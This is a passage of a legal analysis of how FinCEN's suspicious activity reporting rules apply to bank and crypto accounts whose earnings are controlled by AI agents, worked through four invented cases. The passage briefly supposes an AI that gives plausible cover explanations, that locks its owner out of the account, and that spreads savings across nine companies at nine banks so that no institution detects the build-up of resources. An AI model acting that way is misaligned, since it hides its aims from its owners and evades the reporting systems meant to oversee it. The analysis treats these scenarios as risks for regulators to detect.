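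Both proposals come from firms that advise financial companies and could profit from a new compliance task, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong. A bank that knew an agent was operating an account would at least stop mistaking constant activity for a sign of a stolen password, and it would know whom to call. It might also file fewer pointless SARs.

Knowing which AI runs an account doesn't tell the bank what the savings are for, which is harder to establish. Gorelov's demand for traceable reasoning would help more if agents could meet it, but Ruppert's warning applies here too. Few banks are equipped to judge whether an AI's aims are acceptable, and its developers can't yet do so reliably either.

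A customer can replace the model behind an agent, or rewrite its instructions, in a few minutes and without telling the bank. A check on an agent could therefore be out of date the same day, whereas a person's identity documents stay valid for years. Banks would need continuing information from the customer or the AI company, which is presumably why Gorelov includes monitoring as well as an initial check.

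Arbel and colleagues propose certificates that would trace each act of an AI-run company back to its owners. These would solve part of the problem if legislators adopted them. For now, know-your-agent checks are optional for banks.

### Wallets that no institution holds

When no institution holds a crypto wallet, there is nobody to carry out these checks or file a SAR. The duty to file begins only when the money passes through an institution.

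In December 2020, FinCEN proposed a rule that would have made banks and MSBs verify customers' identities, keep records and file reports when those customers dealt with self-held wallets. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026) gives the thresholds as $3,000 for records and $10,000 for reports.

Those reports would have depended on the amount, like the reports banks file on large cash transactions. Suppose an AI had saved $12,000 in its own wallet and sent it to its owner's account at an exchange. The exchange would have had to report the transfer even if the owner produced invoices for all of it. This requirement would have triggered reports on lawful money with no known purpose more dependably than the clause, since nobody would have had to find the money suspicious.

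The crypto industry strongly opposed the proposal. The Treasury's regulatory agenda listed it as withdrawn in April 2024, and Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reported the withdrawal that August, but the formal notice came only on October 5, 2026. FinCEN (2026) said it had considered the public comments and was acting under the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda, as part of an effort to make rules on digital assets "fit-for-purpose".

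On the same day, FinCEN dropped a proposal about mixing services, which pool many people's crypto to hide where it came from. In November it withdrew a third proposal, which would have made institutions collect and pass on identifying information for much smaller international transfers and applied the requirement to crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. FinCEN didn't mention AI agents in its October announcement, but agents that use crypto will meet fewer automatic checks because of these decisions.

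Even the 2020 proposal wouldn't have covered payments from one self-held wallet to another, because no bank or MSB takes part in them. The April 2026 proposal for stablecoin issuers wouldn't require reports on such payments either. An exchange that receives the money can look up the wallet's earlier payments on the public blockchain, but the entries don't normally show who was paying or what the payment was for.

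An AI might also never need an exchange. If a company that rents out computing power accepts crypto, the AI can pay it directly from the wallet. A business that takes crypto only as payment for its own services generally has no SAR duty, so the AI could earn, save and spend the money without any institution having to ask what it was for.

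## Whether an AI's unexplained earnings fit the clause

When an AI earns money by selling something lawful, the bank that receives the money probably doesn't have to report it under the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause, even if nobody can say what the savings are for. That changes if the account holder also can't explain where the money comes from.

The four cases below are invented. In all of them the AI's work is lawful, no tax is overdue, and nobody has lied to the bank or the exchange. Each case meets the first two steps of the test, because deposits are transactions and these total far more than the threshold. The outcome therefore depends on whether the institution has reason to suspect that the deposits lack a purpose or don't fit the customer, and on whether it knows of a reasonable explanation.

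### Case A: the designer's sales agent

A textile designer earns about $4,000 a month licensing her patterns to furniture makers. In March she sets up an AI agent to find buyers, negotiate licenses and send invoices, and she tells her bank about it. By June her deposits have reached $45,000 a month.

The "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause doesn't cover these deposits. Each one is payment for the right to use a pattern, which is an apparent business purpose even though software found the buyer and set the price.

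The customer limb fits better. Her income has risen elevenfold in three months, and the bank's monitoring software will almost certainly flag the increase. If she had said nothing, the bank would be right to treat the June deposits as out of character and would have to look for an explanation.

Telling the bank about the agent changed what it can reasonably expect of her. This part of the clause concerns what "the particular customer" would normally do, and she now has an agent that makes sales all night. But a customer can't make every deposit normal just by announcing it. If she had told the bank to expect $45,000 a month in cash from an agent that sells patterns online, the bank would have had reason to ask more questions. Her actual explanation is believable, and the bank can check it against the invoices and the names of the companies that pay her.

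She could say who had paid her and why, which is a reasonable explanation even if the deposits still surprised the bank. The bank would not need to file a report under either the narrow reading of the clause, which requires it to suspect a violation of law, or the broad reading, which does not. A cautious bank would ask for a few invoices, update her profile and close the alert.

Her main risk is that the analyst who opens the alert in June never sees the message she left in March. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. A bank may have nowhere in its records to note that a customer uses an agent. The analyst would then have to phone her and would get the same explanation a few days later.

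### Case B: the company that only saves

A woman owns a company that sells a scheduling program to veterinary clinics. Three hundred clinics each pay $200 a month, so the company takes in $60,000 a month. An AI wrote the program, sells it and deals with the customers. The company's only expenses are tax and computing, which costs about $12,000 a month. After a year the account holds more than $400,000.

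When the bank calls, the owner readily explains all this and sends the contracts. When the analyst asks what the savings are for, the owner says she doesn't know. She told the AI to build a good business and has never asked it to pay her anything.

Each deposit still has an obvious purpose, because a clinic pays $200 to use the program. Nothing in the clause suggests that only the recipient's plans count, and the clinics are independent of the AI and know what they are buying. A fraudster could invent customers, so the bank should check that some of the clinics exist. Once it has, it can hardly say that their payments have no business purpose.

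The savings don't change this, because the clause is about the purpose of a transaction and doesn't require a purpose for the money that accumulates. Companies and people often keep more cash than they have plans for. A dentist with $400,000 in the bank and nothing she wants to buy hasn't done anything reportable, and no bank would judge her patients' payments by what she might eventually spend them on.

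Looking at the deposits together doesn't help much either, because 3,600 payments for software in a year are a pattern of selling software.

The odd thing about this account is that the company pays no wages, rent or dividends. The customer limb doesn't cover these missing payments, even though it is the natural place to compare the company with similar businesses. It applies to transactions that the customer wouldn't normally make, and a payment that was never made is not a transaction. FinCEN also removed the words "class of customer" from its draft, which makes it harder to judge the company by what software companies normally do. And once the owner has disclosed that an AI runs the business, the bank should expect it to have no payroll.

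Disclosure also leaves the bank less sure of what is normal, because few bankers know what an ordinary month looks like for a company run by an AI. If the $60,000 became $600,000, an analyst might not be able to tell whether that was out of character or just a good month. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, warned that knowing customers' agents will be financial firms' next compliance challenge. Until banks know what to expect from AI-run accounts, the customer limb will be easier to apply to the change from a human-run account to an AI-run one, as in the designer's case, than to what the AI does afterwards.

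### Source and purpose as explanations

"An AI earned it" explains where the company's money came from but not necessarily what it is for, which the owner has said she doesn't know. Whether the bank has a reasonable explanation could therefore depend on whether it needs to know the money's source or its purpose.

The bank rule in eCFR mentions a transaction's "possible purpose" as well as its background, so a regulator could argue that a complete history of the money explains the background but not the purpose. NCUA's *Joint Statement Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications*, the credit union supervisor's copy of the September 2026 joint statement, also lists purpose and source separately.

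But both documents refer to the purpose of a *transaction*, which for incoming money is nearly the same fact as the source. A clinic paid $200 for the program, which explains both where the money came from and why it was paid, so the owner has nothing more to explain about the payment. The words about background and purpose also describe what the bank has to look at and don't set out what the explanation must contain.

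Suppose that in the fourteenth month the AI sends $150,000 to a newly formed company in another state, without an invoice. The bank knows exactly where the money came from, but that doesn't explain why the AI sent it. The bank can't see that the payment bought anything, and the owner can't explain it. On the broad reading, the bank would have to report the transfer. It probably would on the narrow reading too, because moving money between companies for no visible reason is a familiar way to launder it. If the AI had bought Treasury bills instead, the purpose would be obvious.

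The owner could also ask the AI the bank's question. It might answer that it is holding a year of computing costs in reserve and may later hire a support team. If that answer fits the facts, it would probably be enough, as it would be from a human manager, but an AI with a harmful purpose could give the same answer. An owner who honestly says she doesn't know is the most likely to become the subject of a report.

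The deposits alone don't require a report under either reading. Under the narrow reading, the bank would have to suspect a violation, and it has seen contracts, real customers and paid taxes. Under the broad reading, it must report transactions it can't explain, but it can explain why each clinic paid. The bank may be unable to rule out that something is wrong with the company, but that matters only if it can't explain a transaction.

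A cautious bank might well file anyway. A defensive report takes little work, and the analyst would have recorded that the owner doesn't know what the money is for, which would look bad if the company later turned out to be part of a crime. The legal risk of not filing is small, however. FinCEN wrote in 1996 that an inquiry into a missing report would generally look at the facts of the failure and at what it indicated about the bank's compliance systems. A bank with many clinic contracts on file could use them to defend itself on both points.

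The April 2026 proposal on compliance programs would reduce that risk further. But FinCEN intends the proposal to let institutions focus on higher-risk areas, so it might increase the risk at a cautious bank that classified every AI-run company as high-risk.

### Case C: the same income at a crypto exchange

Suppose the clinics pay in stablecoins and the company keeps the coins at a crypto exchange. The exchange is a money services business (MSB), so the MSB version of the clause applies. Each $200 payment is well below the $2,000 threshold, but ten of them together reach it.

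The MSB rule has no customer limb, so the exchange doesn't have to report the income for being unusual. It has to consider only whether the payments have a purpose. The bank rule covers a transaction that "has" no business or apparent lawful purpose, while the MSB rule in eCFR covers a transaction, or the pattern it belongs to, that "serves" none. This wording gives a regulator only a weak argument that a pattern of taking money in and hardly spending any serves no purpose, because a pattern of sales serves the business of selling, and the explanation test in the MSB rule still refers only to "the transaction".

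The exchange therefore has less legal reason to report the company than a bank would, but the payments may look more suspicious to it because it has less information about them. A bank can usually read the clinics' names on their payments, while the exchange may see only 300 wallet addresses sending small sums to an account where most of the money stays.

An AI's unexplained earnings could come from a software business, but they could also come from the victims of a scam. In September FinCEN (2026) urged institutions to look out for crypto investment scams and report them. Greig (2026) notes in *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* that institutions typically saw only one phase of a scam. An exchange that knows this has reason to doubt an account even when the phase it sees looks harmless.

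If the owner can explain the payments by matching contracts to wallet addresses, neither reading requires a report. If she can't, the exchange doesn't know what the payments are for. It would have to file on the broad reading, and probably on the narrow one too, because the pattern closely resembles a scam. The MSB rule gives it 30 days to file from first detecting the facts, without the extra 30 days a bank may take to identify a suspect.

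Her position would be worse if the AI collected the payments in its own wallet and forwarded them once a month. The exchange would then see a single transfer of up to $60,000 from an unfamiliar wallet, and would need her records to learn that the money originally came from veterinary clinics. If the transfers went through a payment company that is also an MSB, that company and the exchange would both have to report anything suspicious, though one complete report would satisfy the duty for both.

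A cautious exchange would ask for the contracts, and would file if a good share of the payments didn't match them.

### Case D: the holder who knows nothing

A warehouse worker earns $3,100 a month. In the fall, his account begins to receive about $25,000 a month from firms in several states. When the bank calls, he says that a friend once helped him connect an AI program to the account that was supposed to make some money, and that he hasn't looked at it since. He doesn't recognize any of the firms. The AI translates technical manuals for them, and they are happy with the work, but neither he nor the bank knows that.

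The customer limb clearly covers these deposits. "An AI earned it" does not explain them, because nobody can tell the bank what the AI did or what the firms were paying for. The bank might still work this out from the payment references or the firms' websites. If it can't, then under the broad reading it must file a suspicious activity report.

The narrow reading leads to the same result. A person who can't explain large sums arriving in his account may be a "money mule", someone whose account criminals use to move money. The joint statement allows banks to warn customers about such schemes, including customers who may be taking part "knowingly or unknowingly". The bank therefore has an ordinary reason to suspect a violation of law. The suspicion is wrong in this case, but the bank doesn't have to discover that before it files a report.

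A cautious bank would file a report and probably restrict or close the account. FinCEN left that choice to banks in 1996, unless an authorized official instructs them in writing. More recently, regulators have worried about customers losing access to banking. FinCEN's copy of the September statement, *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), cites new rules that forbid three federal supervisors from pressuring institutions to drop customers on certain grounds. Those rules bind the supervisors, so a bank may still choose to drop an account its holder can't explain.

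If the worker found the AI's records and showed the bank the translation contracts, he would be in much the same position as the owner of the software company. He still couldn't say what the money was for, but the bank would know why the firms had paid.

### The argument for reporting the software company

The owner of the software company looks much like a nominee, someone who lends her name to an account that another party controls. She didn't choose the customers or the prices, and she can't explain why the money is being saved. The bank has her name, address and cooperation, but it still can't find out what the account is for.

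FinCEN's reasons for adopting the clause suggest that the resemblance between an AI's unexplained earnings and the transactions it covers is more than superficial. FinCEN wanted reports of transactions far outside normal practice even without a definitive link to wrongdoing, because launderers take steps that look lawful. The innocent appearance of each payment therefore doesn't settle whether a bank should report it. One of FinCEN's examples compares payments with the business of the person making them "or on whose behalf the transaction is conducted", so it evidently expected banks to look beyond the person named on the paperwork.

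It also wanted reports because each bank sees only part of what is going on. One AI might run nine companies like this, at nine banks, for nine owners who have never heard of each other. Each bank would see a healthy small business whose owner doesn't know what the savings are for. Together, the companies would be building up more than $400,000 a month, before tax, under the control of a single AI, but only someone with all nine reports could notice. If every bank decides that its own deposits are explained, none of them will file a report.

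The reply is that there is no apparent violation. A nominee is suspicious because the person behind her may be a criminal, under sanctions, or hiding income from the tax authorities. The computer program behind this owner can't own money or owe tax. She owns everything in the account, has told the bank how the business works, and could withdraw the balance at any time. It is hard to name a law that any of the nine owners has broken, even though the nine companies would alarm some people.

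The statute covers suspicious transactions that are relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation. The nine companies might count as suspicious under the definition that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas used in *Flowers*, which requires only a belief that something is wrong. But a fear that an AI is gathering resources for a dangerous purpose is not, by itself, a suspicion that anybody has broken a law. FinCEN's example about looking behind a customer also concerns payments that don't match the business, while the clinics' payments do match it.

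The 2025 guidance on split cash deposits modestly supports the reply. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, the guidance requires a report only if the institution has information that the deposits are designed to evade a reporting requirement. The comparison is imperfect because the rule's evasion category requires that transactions be designed to evade, and the clause doesn't.

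For the software company as described, the reply is the stronger argument, but it depends heavily on the owner being able to withdraw the money. A bank could check this by asking her to make a small transfer herself. If she finds that the AI has changed the login details, the customer no longer controls the account, and the bank has much the same grounds for suspecting unauthorized access as if a thief had changed them. If she makes the transfer easily and leaves the rest of the money where it was, she is a trusting owner, and the bank has no more reason to report her than before.

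### What a report would look like at FinCEN

If the software company's bank did file a report, it would probably tick the box for a transaction with no apparent purpose. The narrative might record that between March and May the company received 900 payments totaling $180,000 from veterinary clinics, that it has no payroll, and that its owner says an AI runs the business and doesn't know how the AI will use the funds. An investigator reading this would immediately understand the situation.

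The investigator would first have to find the report among the 4.8 million that institutions file in a year. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also bring up reports about frauds that used fake voices, companies that sell AI, and scams that promise profits from AI trading. It could also miss the report if another bank's analyst had written "bot" or "automated system" instead. Searching for "agent" would be worse, because filers also use that word for the shops and middlemen that work for money transmitters.

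Reports on the other accounts would be harder to recognize as involving an AI. The exchange might describe suspected scam proceeds and never mention an AI. The warehouse worker's bank would probably describe a money mule, perhaps adding that the customer blamed a computer program. The duty to file is clearest in his case, yet that report might contain the least information about the AI.

FinCEN can pick out a class of reports if it has prepared for them. Morrison Foerster notes that its September study of crypto investment scams identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. According to Greig, the study used reports from about 1,300 institutions and is tied to a 2023 alert on the same kind of scam. FinCEN's alerts commonly ask filers to include a set phrase in their reports so that it can find them later. Without a phrase for AI-run accounts, reports on them would be scattered among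 the hundreds of thousands with the same box ticked.

### Whether an advisory would be enough

FinCEN could publish an advisory on AI-run accounts without amending any rule, and a reasonable bank would then have to know the warning signs in it.

An October 2026 alert would be a useful model for accounts run by AI. It concerns overseas commercial agents who instruct US money-transfer companies to pay other foreign businesses, according to IANS's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* (2026). The banks that handle these payments may know little about the agent, the final recipient or the deal behind the payment. A bank is in a similar position when an AI chooses its customer's payments. FinCEN advised institutions to consider the full circumstances and cautioned that suspicious-activity reports are leads, not proof of wrongdoing.

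That alert connects the missing information to crimes such as terrorist financing, and an advisory on AI would need a similar connection, which it could make for some accounts. FinCEN's warning signs might include a holder who can't say who is paying or why, an owner who has lost the ability to withdraw, and transfers without invoices between companies that the same AI runs. Listing these signs would place the warehouse worker's deposits and the software company's $150,000 transfer more firmly within the clause, and could give banks a phrase to use in their reports.

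But an advisory couldn't make a clinic's $200 subscription a payment with no business purpose. That reading would conflict with the rule's wording, and a court wouldn't have to accept FinCEN's interpretation. FinCEN will have to amend the rule if it wants banks to report lawful earnings simply because they are accumulating under an AI's control.

FinCEN could easily draft the amendment, adding a category for deposits to an account whose transactions an automated system chooses without approval, where the customer can't state a purpose for the balance. Persuading a court that such deposits are suspicious would be harder. The Texas court in *Flowers* wouldn't let FinCEN declare a whole category suspicious "with no proof or sufficient explanation why". Even the Florida court that upheld the real estate rule relied on FinCEN's experience with local reporting orders, as Katten explains. FinCEN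 has no comparable experience with AI-run accounts. Its appeal of *Flowers* has been before the Fifth Circuit since May 11, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur* (2026). Winning the appeal would help FinCEN, but probably wouldn't excuse it from offering some evidence.

Amending a rule is also slow. FinCEN proposed the real estate rule in February 2024, received more than 620 comments, and adopted it that August. Reporting became mandatory on March 1, 2026, and the court struck the rule down on March 19. A rule about AI agents that took as long could be out of date before anyone filed a report under it.

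FinCEN could gather evidence first with a geographic targeting order. Under a separate section of the BSA, the Treasury can require financial institutions in a particular area to report "any transaction", suspicious or not, if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that it needs the information to carry out the Act's purposes. An order lasts 180 days unless the Treasury renews it. A current order requires MSBs in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000.

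A similar order could require the banks and exchanges in one city to report transactions in accounts they know an AI runs. It would have gaps because software has no fixed location and banks often don't know which customers use it. A court might also block the order, at least for some businesses. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs* reports that the Ninth Circuit kept a temporary block on reporting requirements for businesses along the southwest border, agreeing that the business that sued would probably suffer irreparable harm. Still, a few months of reports would give FinCEN a better idea of whether unexplained earnings in AI-run accounts tend to accompany crime.

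A more modest change would require banks to ask whether an AI runs the account and record the answer. The BSA lets the Treasury require "appropriate procedures" from financial institutions. The Texas court held that this power doesn't extend to new reports, but asking customers a question looks much more like a procedure. FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on customer due diligence would be a natural place for this requirement. But the FDIC says the proposal supports the effort to reduce regulatory burdens, so FinCEN seems unlikely to add a question for every customer.

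Congress or a state could also change the answer without amending the reporting rule. If a law required people to supervise the money their AI systems hold, an owner who couldn't explain a growing balance might be breaking it. Her bank could then suspect a violation, and deposits from an AI's customers could become reportable even under the narrow reading.

### The four cases compared

The answers in the table are based on the law as of early December 2026, except in the last column, which shows what the answers would be if FinCEN had issued an advisory of the kind described above.

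| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What a cautious institution would probably do | Effect of an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: designer who disclosed her agent | No report | No report | Check some invoices, update her profile, close the alert | Little or none |
| B: software company that only saves | No report | Probably no report on the deposits; a report if money leaves without explanation | Check the customers and perhaps file anyway | More reports on unexplained transfers; still no duty to report the sales |
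| C: same income at an exchange | No report if the payments match real customers; otherwise probably a report | No report if the payments match real customers; otherwise a report | Ask for contracts and file if too many payments don't match | Could help the exchange tell an AI's sales from a scam |
| D: holder who can't account for the activity | Probably a report | A report, unless the bank finds the explanation itself | File, and probably restrict or close the account | Makes the duty clearer and the report easier to find |
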